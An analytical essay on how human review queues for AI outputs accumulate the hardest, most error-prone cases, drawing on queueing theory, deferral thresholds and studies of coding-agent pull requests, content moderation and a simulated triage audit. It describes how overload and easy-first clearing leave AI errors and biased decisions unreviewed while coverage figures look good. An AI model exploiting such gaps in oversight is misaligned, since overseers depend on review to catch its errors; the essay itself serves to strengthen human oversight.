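# Adverse selection in human review queues for AI outputs

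## How a review queue comes to hold the hardest cases

Organisations that use AI often have a person check its outputs before anyone relies on them. The outputs waiting for that check form a review queue, and those still undecided at a given moment are its backlog. Some cases take reviewers a minute, while others wait for a week. If the cases that wait are also the most likely to contain a mistake, the backlog will have a higher error rate than the AI's output as a whole. The organisation may not notice, because its error figures come from completed reviews.

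A review queue comes to hold the hardest cases through a form of adverse selection, here meaning that a pool gets worse because its better or simpler members leave first. The term comes from insurance, where healthy policyholders drop out as premiums rise. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. In a review queue, this can happen without anyone hiding information, as long as some cases take longer than others.

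Coding agents offer a well-documented example. These AI systems write changes to software and submit each one as a pull request, a proposal that someone then merges into the project or closes. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 33,596 of these pull requests, opened in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Projects merged 57.7% of the accepted ones within six minutes, but accepted ones that first drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found a similar spread among bug fixes. Projects merged 65.0% of the agents' fixes, most of them quickly but some after a long delay.

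Many of those six-minute merges had no reviewer, so they shouldn't be read as easy cases that a person cleared. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and found that most AI-written pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed another sample over time and found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written changes. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. People now look at most of this code, though often the only person looking is the developer who launched the agent.

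Managers tend to take two numbers from a queue like this. Coverage is the share of all outputs that received a review. The completed-review error rate is the share of finished reviews in which the reviewer found an error. Either number can be used to support a throughput claim, which is the argument that a system is safe because people reviewed many of its outputs, reviewed a large share of them, or reviewed them quickly. The strength of that argument depends on which outputs were not counted.

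### Four meanings of "hard"

A case can be hard in four ways: it takes a long time to review, reviewers often misjudge it however much time they have, the AI is likely to have gotten it wrong, or an error would be harmful. People often confuse these properties, but in practice a case can have some without the others.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish correctness from what they call reviewability, which is roughly whether a change comes with enough context and evidence for a reviewer to assess it. A correct change with no rationale or tests can take longer to review than an unfinished one that explains its purpose and notes what is missing.

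The opposite combination, quick to review and hard to judge, is worse. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. One recurring complaint was "surface plausibility", meaning that AI code looks clean and idiomatic, so reviewers relax and approve it faster. This is what practitioners report, not a measurement. But if they are right, a plausible mistake leaves the queue early with an approval, and changing the order of review won't bring it back.

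Higher-stakes changes seem to stay open longer in at least one study. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports a median time from opening to closing of 3.92 hours for security-related changes by AI agents, against 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest. Timestamps alone are not enough to tell whether reviewers were reading carefully or putting off opening the changes.

Adverse selection occurs whenever some kinds of cases leave the queue more slowly than others. It damages oversight only if the slow cases also tend to have at least one of the other three properties. If a team's slow cases are just long reports that take an hour to read and are nearly always fine, the backlog fills with long reports and the result is delay. If the slow cases are the safer ones, the backlog is safer than the finished cases, and leaving it for last does little harm.

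### A batch of 1,000 outputs

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 outputs enter the queue at once. Of these, 800 are easy, and reviewers clear half of the remaining easy ones each day. The other 200 are hard, meaning slow to review, and reviewers clear only a tenth of the remaining hard ones each day. Errors occur in 2% of the easy outputs and 20% of the hard ones, so the batch contains 56 errors, a rate of 5.6%. The example assumes for now that reviewers catch every error in the outputs they finish.

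| End of day | Cleared | Error rate among cleared | Backlog | Hard share of backlog | Error rate in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 2.9% | 580 | 31% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 638 | 3.1% | 362 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 754 | 3.3% | 246 | 59% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 857 | 3.7% | 143 | 83% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 929 | 4.5% | 71 | 99% | 19.8% |

After three days, reviewers have cleared 754 outputs, about three-quarters of the work. Only 7% of these were hard, and their error rate was 3.3%. The error rate in the remaining quarter is nearly four times as high, but a manager looking at the figures for the reviewed outputs will probably guess that it is about the same.

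The batch starts with one hard case for every four easy ones. Each day, nine-tenths of the waiting hard cases and half of the easy ones remain, so the ratio of hard to easy cases in the backlog grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After *t* days the ratio is 0.25 × 1.8^*t*, or 1.46 hard cases for every easy one on day three. Any lasting difference in speed compounds this way, though a smaller one takes longer to produce the same ratio.

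The error rate among cleared cases also rises gradually, from 2.9% to 4.5%, which could easily be mistaken for the AI getting worse even though it produced the whole batch at once. If reviewers finish all 1,000 cases, the rate reaches the correct 5.6%. The problem matters when someone acts on the figures before the queue is empty, or when reviewers never finish it.

If reviewers catch only half the errors in the hard cases they finish, rather than all of them, the published day-three rate looks even better, falling from 3.3% to 2.6%.

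If the hard cases also had a 2% error rate, every error figure in the table would be 2%, but hard cases would still make up 59% of the backlog at the end of day three. Unequal review speeds are therefore enough to make slow cases build up in the backlog. Whether slow cases are also more likely to contain errors is an empirical question, and nobody seems to have followed a single queue of AI outputs and measured the error rate of what was left in it. The evidence is indirect and comes from waiting times in code review and hospitals, experiments on how well people judge AI work, and the statistics of missing data.

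### Queues that never empty

Most queues receive new outputs every day rather than starting with a batch and draining. By Little's law, the average number of items waiting in such a queue equals their average arrival rate multiplied by their average waiting time, or *L* = λ*W*.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof that a queue's average backlog equals the number of items per day times the average wait in days. Suppose someone watches a queue for a month and makes one mark each day for every item waiting. Dividing the total marks by the number of days gives the average backlog, and dividing them by the number of items gives the average wait. The result doesn't depend on the order in which people take the items, and Little shows that it also holds for each class of items separately.

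Suppose 80 easy and 20 hard outputs arrive each day, and the easy ones wait one day on average while the hard ones wait ten. The backlog then holds 80 × 1 = 80 easy cases and 20 × 10 = 200 hard ones. Hard cases make up 20% of arrivals but 71% of the backlog. With the same error rates as before, 14.9% of the backlog is wrong, compared with 5.6% of arrivals.

This queue is stable, with as many hard cases leaving each day as entering, so published figures based on completed reviews can still give the AI's overall error rate correctly. Over a long stretch, reviewers finish 80 easy and 20 hard cases a day, and if they catch every error, the error rate among completed reviews is 5.6%, which matches the AI's true rate. However, it is a poor estimate of the error rate among outputs still waiting for review. That matters a lot to an organisation that uses outputs while they wait, though it may not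 matter much to one that holds every output until someone has checked it.

### When work arrives faster than people can review it

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and states the usual condition from queueing theory. For reviewers to keep up, the number of tasks arriving per day, times the average human time per task, must stay below the hours the team has each day. At or above that limit, waits grow without bound. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes the same relationship as a running balance, in which the next period's backlog, in hours of work, is the current backlog plus the hours that arrive, minus the hours reviewers have, and never less than zero.

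Suppose an easy case takes six minutes to review, a hard one takes an hour, and the team has 18 hours a day for review. The 80 easy and 20 hard cases that arrive each day need 8 + 20 = 28 hours. Suppose too that the team practises easy-first clearing, finishing the quickest or simplest items before the others, whether by rule or by habit. (There is a real defence of this in scheduling theory.) Each day the team reviews all 80 easy cases and has 10 hours left for 10 hard ones, so the backlog grows by 10 hard cases. After 30 days it holds 300 outputs, all of them hard and about 60 of them wrong. A hard case that arrives then would wait about 30 days for review.

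The published numbers for that month look excellent, with 90% coverage and a 4.0% error rate among completed reviews. Unlike the rate in the batch example, this one won't rise toward 5.6% over time, because the missing cases are never reviewed. Naito instead measures coverage as the reviewer hours available divided by the hours needed, which gives 64% for this team. The two coverage figures differ only because the first counts a six-minute case and a one-hour case as one review each.

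Naito argues that where anyone can submit, as at patent offices and academic journals, review load can compound while capacity grows linearly, so load must eventually exceed capacity. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rates are assumptions, and the argument doesn't apply to places like hospital departments, where the caseload limits the volume, so this kind of overload isn't inevitable. But sudden jumps do occur. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

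### Where the sorting happens

So far, cases have been sorted only by how fast reviewers finish them. In practice, selection happens when the organisation chooses which cases to send to reviewers, when reviewers choose which to pick up, and when cases expire or get through unread.

Deferral is a rule by which a system handles some items itself and passes the rest to people. Software projects use an informal version of it. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent-written test changes were merged without human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (tidying that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate varied only from 8% to 14% across types. They take this as a sign that projects decide what to check by how risky it looks, which seems right. If so, the queue is designed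 to start out harder than the AI's output as a whole, and there is no human verdict on the changes that skipped it.

Reviewers then choose among the cases in front of them. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they defer, reroute, audit or reject AI-written changes that arrive with no rationale, no testing beyond the automatic checks, or nobody who will answer for the code afterwards. They don't turn AI-written changes away on principle. These are questionnaire answers, some about hypothetical scenarios, so real behaviour may differ. A missing rationale makes a change slower to review and plausibly harder to judge correctly, so the changes left waiting may also be the ones reviewers are more likely to misjudge.

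Some cases also leave the queue unread because they expire. Russo points out that bots sometimes merge pull requests, that projects have rules for closing stale ones, and that the records don't show which closures happened this way. Almost all the cases that expire are slow ones. With a ten-day limit on the batch of 1,000, fewer than one easy case would reach it, but about 70 hard ones would, 14 of them wrong. Expiry would clear the backlog, but if it means rejection, the team would throw away about 56 good outputs. If it means automatic approval, a quarter of all the errors in the batch would go through unread.

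Other cases go through unread much sooner. In Russo's comparison, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human pull requests in the same projects. Some of these merges may be harmless, since a developer can read the agent's code before submitting it.

Pressure of work probably makes it worse, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that this needs no laziness on anyone's part. In their model a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

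π* = θ / (κ*K*)

Here *K* is the loss if an error escapes, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the value of a minute of the reviewer's time. When the queue is long, each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so θ rises, and so does the threshold, the probability of error below which a draft isn't worth checking. In one illustration, making risky drafts more common raises the threshold from about 11% to about 33%. A sensible reviewer in that queue would pass a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong without checking it, and whoever compiles the figures decides whether that draft counts as "reviewed". The parameters are made up, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

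### Four views and what divides them

There are roughly four views about what to do. One is to keep clearing the quickest cases first, because this gets the most cases decided and keeps the average wait short. Another is that people should see only the difficult cases, so developers should focus on good deferral rules. A third, more statistical view is that reviewers can keep their working habits if the biased rates are corrected with a random audit, which checks a random sample of everything the AI produced, whether or not reviewers had reached it. The fourth is that none of this helps much while people can't judge the hard cases. Supporters of this view work on scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not judge unaided.

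Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is whether the cases reviewers leave are riskier or only longer. If they are only longer, clearing the quick cases first does little harm beyond delay. The second is how well people judge the cases that remain. Whether it makes sense to send them only difficult cases depends on this, and a random audit is also subject to its auditors' mistakes. The third is what we can conclude from a count of completed reviews when the cases missing from it are not a random sample.

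## The case for clearing the quickest cases first

When one reviewer has a fixed set of cases, reviewing them from shortest to longest gives the lowest average finishing time. This is one of the oldest results in scheduling theory.

Suppose four AI outputs need 2, 3, 4 and 60 minutes of review. If the reviewer takes the shortest first, the reviews finish after 2, 5, 9 and 69 minutes, an average of 21.25. If the reviewer takes the longest first, they finish after 60, 64, 67 and 69 minutes, an average of 65. The reviewer works for 69 minutes either way. But with the shortest first, three people get their answers within nine minutes instead of waiting more than an hour, and the fourth waits nine minutes longer.

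The proof works by swapping neighbouring jobs. In any order that isn't shortest-first, some job of *a* minutes comes directly before a shorter one of *b* minutes. If the reviewer starts the pair at time *t*, the two jobs finish at *t* + *a* and *t* + *a* + *b*, which add up to 2*t* + 2*a* + *b*. Swapping them changes the sum to 2*t* + 2*b* + *a*, which is less by *a* − *b*. The other jobs' finishing times stay the same, because the pair takes *a* + *b* minutes in either order. Each swap therefore lowers the total, and swaps remain possible until the jobs are in order of length.

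In the example, switching from longest-first to shortest-first saves 175 minutes of waiting in total, and 171 of them come from moving the 60-minute output to the end. The order of the three short outputs hardly matters, so a reviewer who can tell "a few minutes" from "an hour" gets nearly all of the benefit. Harchol-Balter and Scully make a similar point about computer systems in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*. Sorting jobs into three size classes gives an average delay close to that of exact ordering.

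A related idea has worked for people with heavy caseloads. *Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (Grosof and Hurtado-Lange, 2025) describes an Italian courthouse where judges began to estimate how many hearings each case needed, schedule them all in advance, and give priority to cases close to completion. The average case then took about 12% less time, with no additional judges or funding.

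### New arrivals and long waits

When new work keeps arriving, the rule becomes shortest remaining processing time, or SRPT. The worker always does the job with the least work left, switching if a shorter one comes in. With a single worker, SRPT keeps the number of unfinished jobs as low as possible at every moment, for any pattern of arrivals. By Little's law, it therefore also gives the lowest average time in the system.

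Under shortest-remaining-processing-time (SRPT) scheduling, a long job may wait indefinitely while shorter ones keep arriving, a problem called starvation. In *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001) compared SRPT with a policy that shares the worker equally among all waiting jobs. They found the unfairness to long jobs "surprisingly small" when job sizes are heavy-tailed, with a few enormous jobs making up much of the work. Yang and Shakkottai summarise the result in *Asymptotic Evaluation of Delay in the SRPT Scheduler*: however busy the system, at most 1% of jobs have a longer expected completion time under SRPT than under equal sharing.

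Serving the shortest jobs first can help large jobs too. Harchol-Balter, Schroeder and colleagues explain why in *Size-based Scheduling to Improve Web Performance*, using web requests, where the largest 1% typically make up more than half of the work. Under shortest remaining processing time (SRPT) scheduling, a request just below that top 1% never has to wait for the larger ones, so it competes with less than half of the work instead of all of it, as it would under equal sharing. Even the largest request gets its turn when the server runs out of smaller ones, and it gains priority as its remaining work shrinks. When they modified a web server to work roughly this way and ran it at 95% of its capacity, only 500 of a million requests finished later than under equal sharing.

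It's unclear how much of this carries over to human review, because it depends on three conditions.

The first is the heavy tail. In the earlier example of the overloaded team, the one-hour cases make up most of the work, but they are a fifth of all cases, not a hundredth. No review in that queue takes more than an hour, so the job sizes are light-tailed. Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2026) note in *SPLIT* that for light-tailed sizes, SRPT does worst of all on extreme waits, and taking jobs in order of arrival does much better.

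The second is that a worker can drop a job and pick it up later without losing any progress. A server sending a file can do this, but a reviewer who stops halfway through a long report probably has to reread some of it.

The third condition matters most, and it is that the worker has enough time for all the work. Dong and Ibrahim, in *SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers*, analysed what happens otherwise, in a large system where customers give up after waiting too long. There is a cutoff length τ at which the jobs no longer than τ use up all the available capacity:

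λ · E[*S* · 1(*S* ≤ τ)] = *s*

Here λ is the arrival rate, *S* is the length of a job, *s* is the number of servers, and the indicator 1(*S* ≤ τ) counts only jobs no longer than the cutoff τ. As the system grows, SRPT immediately serves nearly every job below the cutoff and almost none above it, so the queue consists of long jobs that will eventually leave unserved. In a review queue with expiry dates, those would be the cases that expire unread.

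Dong and Ibrahim also proved that no other rule completes more jobs in this situation. SRPT gives the shortest average wait among the customers it serves and the longest among those who give up. So a manager who looks only at finished reviews would see the best possible waiting time, even though the long cases never get reviewed. Defenders of easy-first clearing can fairly reply that some people would go unserved under any rule, and that this one leaves the fewest unserved.

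### When some delays cost more

The swapping proof treats a minute of delay as equally bad for every job. If it isn't, each job needs a weight, *w*, for what each minute of delay costs. Putting job *a* before job *b* makes *b* wait *a* minutes longer, at a cost of *a* × *w_b*. The opposite order costs *b* × *w_a*. Job *a* should therefore go first whenever

*w_a* / *a* > *w_b* / *b*

This is Smith's rule, named after a 1956 paper by W. E. Smith. Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues build their chapter on weighted completion times in *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) around it. Queueing theorists call the version for jobs that keep arriving the cμ-rule. As Harchol-Balter and Scully describe it, each job's priority is its holding cost (the money lost per second while it is unfinished) divided by its remaining size.

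If the 60-minute output in the first example has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, its ratio is 100/60, or 1.67, while the two-minute output's is only 0.5, so the long one goes first. The plain average finishing time rises from 21.25 minutes to 64, but the total weighted delay falls from 6,916 to 6,196. A weight above 15 is enough to move the long output ahead of the four-minute one, and a weight above 30 puts it first.

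Shortest-first is guaranteed to be the best order only when delay is equally harmful for every item. That may be roughly true where an organisation holds each output until someone has checked it, since the harm is then the lost use of the output. It's less plausible where people use outputs before anyone has reviewed them, because the harm then comes from uncaught errors and depends on how likely an error is and how bad it would be.

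In an hour, the overloaded team can review ten easy cases, with an error rate of 2%, or one hard case, with an error rate of 20%. If reviewers catch every error they look at, they find 0.2 errors an hour on average either way, and Smith's rule gives a tie if all errors are equally harmful. With 18 hours a day, the team completes 90 reviews if it clears easy cases first and 18 if it clears hard cases first, but finds an average of 3.6 errors in both cases. This fivefold difference in coverage with no difference in errors caught is a reason to be cautious about using coverage as a safety claim.

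Small changes break the tie. Hard cases should go first if their errors do twice as much harm, but easy cases should go first if reviewers catch only half of the errors in hard ones. The weighted rule therefore makes the right order depend on numbers that most teams don't have, but it doesn't refute clearing easy cases first.

Reviewers also need those numbers before they have read the case. Rough guesses at time are often good enough. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a project report to the US National Science Foundation, found that Smith's rule stays nearly optimal when it uses expected times instead of exact ones, even with several machines working in parallel. But *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019) traces most of the trouble with wrong estimates to large jobs that were underestimated. As these jobs near their supposed end, they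 rise to very high priority and block everything behind them. In *PSBS* (2014), which simulated schedulers using estimated job sizes, about 8% of jobs under the shortest remaining processing time rule (SRPT) took more than 100 times their own length to finish.

A timer can limit the damage. Harchol-Balter and Scully describe a policy that treats every job as short at first and moves it to a separate queue for long jobs if it hasn't finished within a set time. A review team could give every output ten minutes and pass any that are still undecided to another reviewer. The team would lose some of those ten minutes, since the next reviewer has to start again.

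Wrong guesses about a case's stakes are harder to notice than wrong guesses about its length. A reviewer who is still reading after an hour knows the case wasn't short, but a case wrongly marked as low-stakes can sit at the back of the queue uncorrected unless an error in it causes visible harm.

### An audit queue ordered by risk

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, tested a queue ordered by risk in a simulation. Invented disaster victims arrive needing hospital beds, and AI agents decide who gets one. The victims come in pairs who share a medical condition and story but differ in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or body type. If the two get different outcomes, Arslan counts the pair as biased. Four agents assess severity, three allocate beds and two audit the allocations. All nine are copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from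 2024. The full experiment, which also included a single agent that audited itself, ran 192 episodes with 2,304 pairs.

In some episodes the auditors could review decisions without limit, and in others they could review only one per time step. The share of biased outcomes that went undetected was 18.4% without the limit and 43.8% with it. Almost all of the difference came from decisions that nobody reviewed. Coverage fell from 100% to 65.6%, while the share of biased outcomes caught among those reviewed went from 81.6% to 85.7%, a difference well within chance. The percentages are consistent with 32 biased pairs in the episodes with the limit, of which the auditors missed 14. They never reviewed 11 of those and reviewed the other three without objecting.

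Arslan then reran the overloaded episodes, with auditors first reviewing decisions that denied treatment or whose written rationale named a protected attribute, instead of reviewing in order of arrival. Coverage rose to 91.7% (p = 0.028) and undetected bias fell to 20.8% (p = 0.092). The drop in undetected bias is suggestive but not established, and it rests on very few cases, since the percentages fit five missed pairs out of 24. The rerun used the same random seeds, but the number of biased pairs seems to have dropped from 32 to 24, so the two queues did not face the same biased decisions.

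This is some evidence for the weighted rule, but it tests only the weights, because every audit used one slot and so no case was longer than another. The comparison was with first-come-first-served, so it doesn't show how easy-first clearing would have done. The risk signal was also clearer than in most real queues, because a rationale that mentions someone's religion is already close to the evidence an auditor is looking for.

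The finding that overload hurt coverage but not judgment is the least likely to carry over to people. Arslan had expected the opposite, based on research on human auditors under time pressure. But a language model uses the same computation for its tenth review as for its first, and nobody was pressing it to finish. Still, the result shows that a reviewer with an overloaded queue can miss many more problems even if each review is as good as before.

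### Ageing and reserved time

Defenders of shortest-first have two standard answers to starvation. One is ageing, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits. A common version ranks jobs by waiting time plus expected length, divided by expected length. A one-hour case that has waited ten hours scores 11, and a six-minute case reaches the same score after one hour. The long case goes ahead of any six-minute case that has waited less than a tenth as long, so it eventually gets reviewed, while short cases still move faster.

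Ageing doesn't add reviewer hours, though, so the overloaded team still falls behind by ten hours a day whatever order it uses. Under ageing, easy cases would start to pile up too. The backlog would then be more like the AI's output as a whole, but the team would finish fewer reviews and the average wait would be longer.

The other answer is to reserve some capacity for long jobs. With one worker this always delays the short ones, but with several it can help overall. Under plain shortest-first, a team tends to finish the small jobs together, leaving one person on a long job and the others with nothing to do. Grosof and Hurtado-Lange used this observation to design the first policy proved to beat SRPT on average time with several servers. It departs from SRPT only when there is exactly one more job than servers, and then it sometimes serves the largest job and leaves the second-largest waiting.

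Li and colleagues went further by having one server always work on the largest job available while the rest work shortest-first. They proved that for heavy-tailed job sizes, no policy does better on extreme waits as long as the total load on *n* servers is below (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity. Three reviewers would therefore have to be busy less than two-thirds of the time. In one simulation with three servers at half load, the policy gave shorter response times than shortest-first in the slowest 0.1% but longer ones at the 99th percentile. For busier systems, they reserve the server for jobs above a chosen size.

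These proofs don't cover badly overloaded review teams, but the effect of reserving time for hard cases is simple to calculate. The team in the example already spends ten hours a day on hard cases, so reserving six hours for them would change nothing. If easy arrivals rose from 80 to 180 a day, clearing easy cases first would take all 18 hours, and the team would never review a hard case. Reserving six hours would then let it review six hard cases a day instead of 60 easy ones. At the error rates assumed earlier, each group contains 1.2 errors on average, so the team would find just as many mistakes while reporting far fewer reviews.

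## The case for sending people only the difficult cases

Reserving hours for hard cases still leaves reviewers reading many easy ones, nearly all of which are fine. Supporters of deferral would remove those from the queue. The system would settle its high-confidence outputs, and people would review the cases where they are most likely to change the result. The queue would then consist of hard cases by design, so a difficult backlog wouldn't by itself indicate a problem.

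The largest platforms have hardly any alternative to sending people only the difficult cases, because reviewers can't see every post and the platforms have to choose which ones to show them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

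For a smaller team, the gain depends on what happens to outputs while they wait. The overloaded team described earlier receives 80 easy and 20 hard outputs a day and has 18 hours to review them. If the system could recognise the easy outputs perfectly and release them unread, the hard ones would still need 20 hours, so the backlog would grow by two cases a day instead of ten. The team would find 3.6 errors a day on average, the same as when it cleared the easy cases first, and would still miss two. With easy-first clearing, both of those errors sit in the backlog. With deferral, 1.6 go out in unread easy outputs and 0.4 wait in the backlog. An organisation that uses outputs while they wait is no worse off with deferral, because the same number of errors go uncaught before use. An organisation that would otherwise hold every output until someone had checked it gets 98 decisions a day instead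 of 90, but it also releases 1.6 errors a day that it would not have released otherwise.

### Setting a confidence threshold

The simplest deferral rule compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss if a wrong one gets out, and *c* the cost of a review. Accepting the output unread costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, if reviewers always get the answer right. The system should therefore accept whenever

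*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a review costs $40 and an error costs $800, a review is worth paying for when the output has less than a 95% chance of being right. An output with a 97% chance of being right has an expected loss of $24, which is less than the price of a review. At 90%, the expected loss is $80, so a person should review it.

In place of *p*, however, the system has only a score, such as a model's stated confidence or the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. To turn the score into a probability, someone has to check past outputs, group them by score, and count how often the outputs in each group were right. A score is calibrated if outputs scored at 90% are right 90% of the time.

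When confidence scores are too high, the system accepts outputs that it should send for review. If outputs scored at 97% are really right 85% of the time, each one carries an expected loss of $120, three times the cost of a review. Reviewers can't catch these errors, however carefully they work, because none of them reaches the queue. The organisation can fix this by moving the threshold if higher scores still go with higher accuracy. Otherwise, no threshold will separate the good outputs from the bad.

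In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as the score. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on school-level maths problems. On medical exam questions it was almost no guide until all 20 answers matched, and even then the two models in the main experiments were right only 79% and 68% of the time. Larger models may do better, but an organisation would have to check this on its own work.

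A good confidence score can matter more than a slightly better model. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. A policy then accepts the answer or passes the case to a clinician. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. The two would nearly tie on an accuracy leaderboard, but clinicians would have about a third more cases to read with GPT-5.4.

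### Letting the queue move the threshold

Every case sent to a busy review team delays the cases behind it. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this delay, because it is based on the same penalty for each review however busy the team is. Several recent models therefore add a penalty for the delay to the penalty for the review itself.

In the model by Saketos and colleagues, adding a question to a queue that is already *b* long has a cost *M*(*b*), made up of the expert's fee and the extra waiting that the question causes. If *h* is the AI's accuracy at the question's score and *c_e* is the cost of a wrong answer, the best policy defers when

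*h* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*c_e*

This is the earlier rule, except that the penalty for sending a case to a person rises as the queue grows, so a longer queue lowers the accuracy an answer needs to go out unread. In one set of simulations, making the penalty for each question's waiting time a hundred times larger cut the share sent to experts from 49.6% to 22.9% and the accuracy of the whole system from 91.3% to 81.1%. The model alone would have scored 67.8%.

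The policy is optimal only for the penalties it is given, so a manager who sets a high penalty for delay will get a short queue but more wrong answers, and those errors won't be visible in the queue. Ignoring the queue can be worse, though. With the slowest experts tested, rules that ignored congestion kept the queue full in 41% to 56% of rounds.

Lykouris and Weng start from the two thresholds that content platforms typically use. The platform removes posts whose expected harm is above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. They object that this rule depends only on average harm. If a type of post is usually harmless but occasionally terrible, reviewing it may help more than reviewing a type that is always mildly borderline. They add that fixed thresholds send reviewers too many posts in busy periods and too few in quiet ones.

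Their own rule sends a post to review when

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per period from the platform's best guess about that type of post, ℓ is how long the post will stay in view, *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β sets how much congestion the platform tolerates. Suppose a wrong decision causes 1 unit of harm per period. If half the posts of a type are harmful, keeping or removing them all is wrong half the time, so *r* is 0.5. If 95% are harmful, the platform can remove them all and be wrong only 5% of the time, so *r* is 0.05. Human reviewers therefore get the posts where the platform's best guess is unreliable and that will stay in view for a long time.

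### When the AI gets less reliable

The models above assume that the AI's accuracy at a given score is constant. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) lets it drift, so that the same score sometimes means a higher chance of error. That is a reason to send more cases to people, but drift also increases the demand for people's time, and this scarcity is a reason to send fewer.

Under the cost functions in their simulation, congestion could cancel the effect of drift on how many cases go to people. An automated decision with risk score *s* costs 50*s*² in normal times and 100*s*² during drift, and a review has a fee of 2. The system should send a case to a person when automating it would cost more than the fee plus the cost of delay. If the delay costs 6, the threshold is √(8/50), or 0.4. Drift alone would lower it to √(8/100), about 0.28, so more cases would go to people. But if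 drift also raised the cost of delay to 14, the threshold would be √(16/100), which is 0.4 again. With a delay cost above 14, the system would send fewer cases to people when the AI got worse.

Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that the direct increase in risk always outweighs the increase in harm from delay. They argue that this is typically true where a missed error does far more harm than a wait, as in fraud or healthcare. The assumption seems plausible for a short episode with a well-staffed team, but less so for a team that is already behind.

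In the simulation, a policy that responded to both the queue and the drift had a total cost 55% lower than a fixed threshold. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the fixed threshold hardly used the five reviewers, who had an average of 0.22 cases on hand between them. The stated capacity of 7.5 tasks a minute is also inconsistent with five reviewers doing 1.2 each, which gives 6. A comparison with a policy that responded to the queue but not the drift is more informative. Adding drift lowered the total cost by only about 4%, but it cut severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

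Their most useful result for a manager is a limit that applies whatever threshold is chosen. An organisation first decides which cases are too risky to automate, in normal times and during drift. If those cases arrive faster, on long-run average, than reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows without bound or some of the cases go out unread. Suppose four such cases arrive per minute in normal times and ten during drift, and drift occurs a fifth of the time. The average is 5.2 a minute, so a team that can review six a minute will cope, although its backlog will grow by four a minute during drift. The overloaded team exceeds this limit if every hard case needs a person, because its hard cases alone take 20 hours and it has 18.

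Past demand is a poor guide to how many more experts to hire. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) models AI workflows that can respond to a failure by attempting their own repairs or by first asking an expert to diagnose the problem. In its controlled simulations, larger expert pools drew more requests before any repair attempt, because asking had become easier. Under other conditions, extra experts reduced the hours of diagnosis, because workflows could try a repair first and still get help if it failed. Old request counts reflect choices that people and systems made when experts were scarce, and those choices change with team size.

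### How much checking a draft receives

In all of these models, a case either goes to a person or doesn't. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long the person should spend on it, and their answer limits what we can conclude from a completed review.

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability π, and each hour of checking removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. After *r* hours the chance that the error is still there is π*e*^(−κ*r*), where κ measures how effective the checking is. With θ as the cost of an hour of attention and *K* as the loss from an escaped error, the reviewer wants to minimise

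θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*)

A little more checking costs θ per hour and saves κ*K*π*e*^(−κ*r*) per hour. The saving is greatest at the start, when it is κ*K*π. If even that is less than θ, the reviewer shouldn't begin. This gives the threshold introduced earlier, π* = θ/(κ*K*). Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until the saving has fallen to θ, which takes

*r** = (1/κ) ln(π/π*)

At that point the remaining risk equals π*, the threshold below which the reviewer wouldn't have looked at the draft. Every checked draft therefore leaves review with the same chance of still containing an error, however risky it was to begin with.

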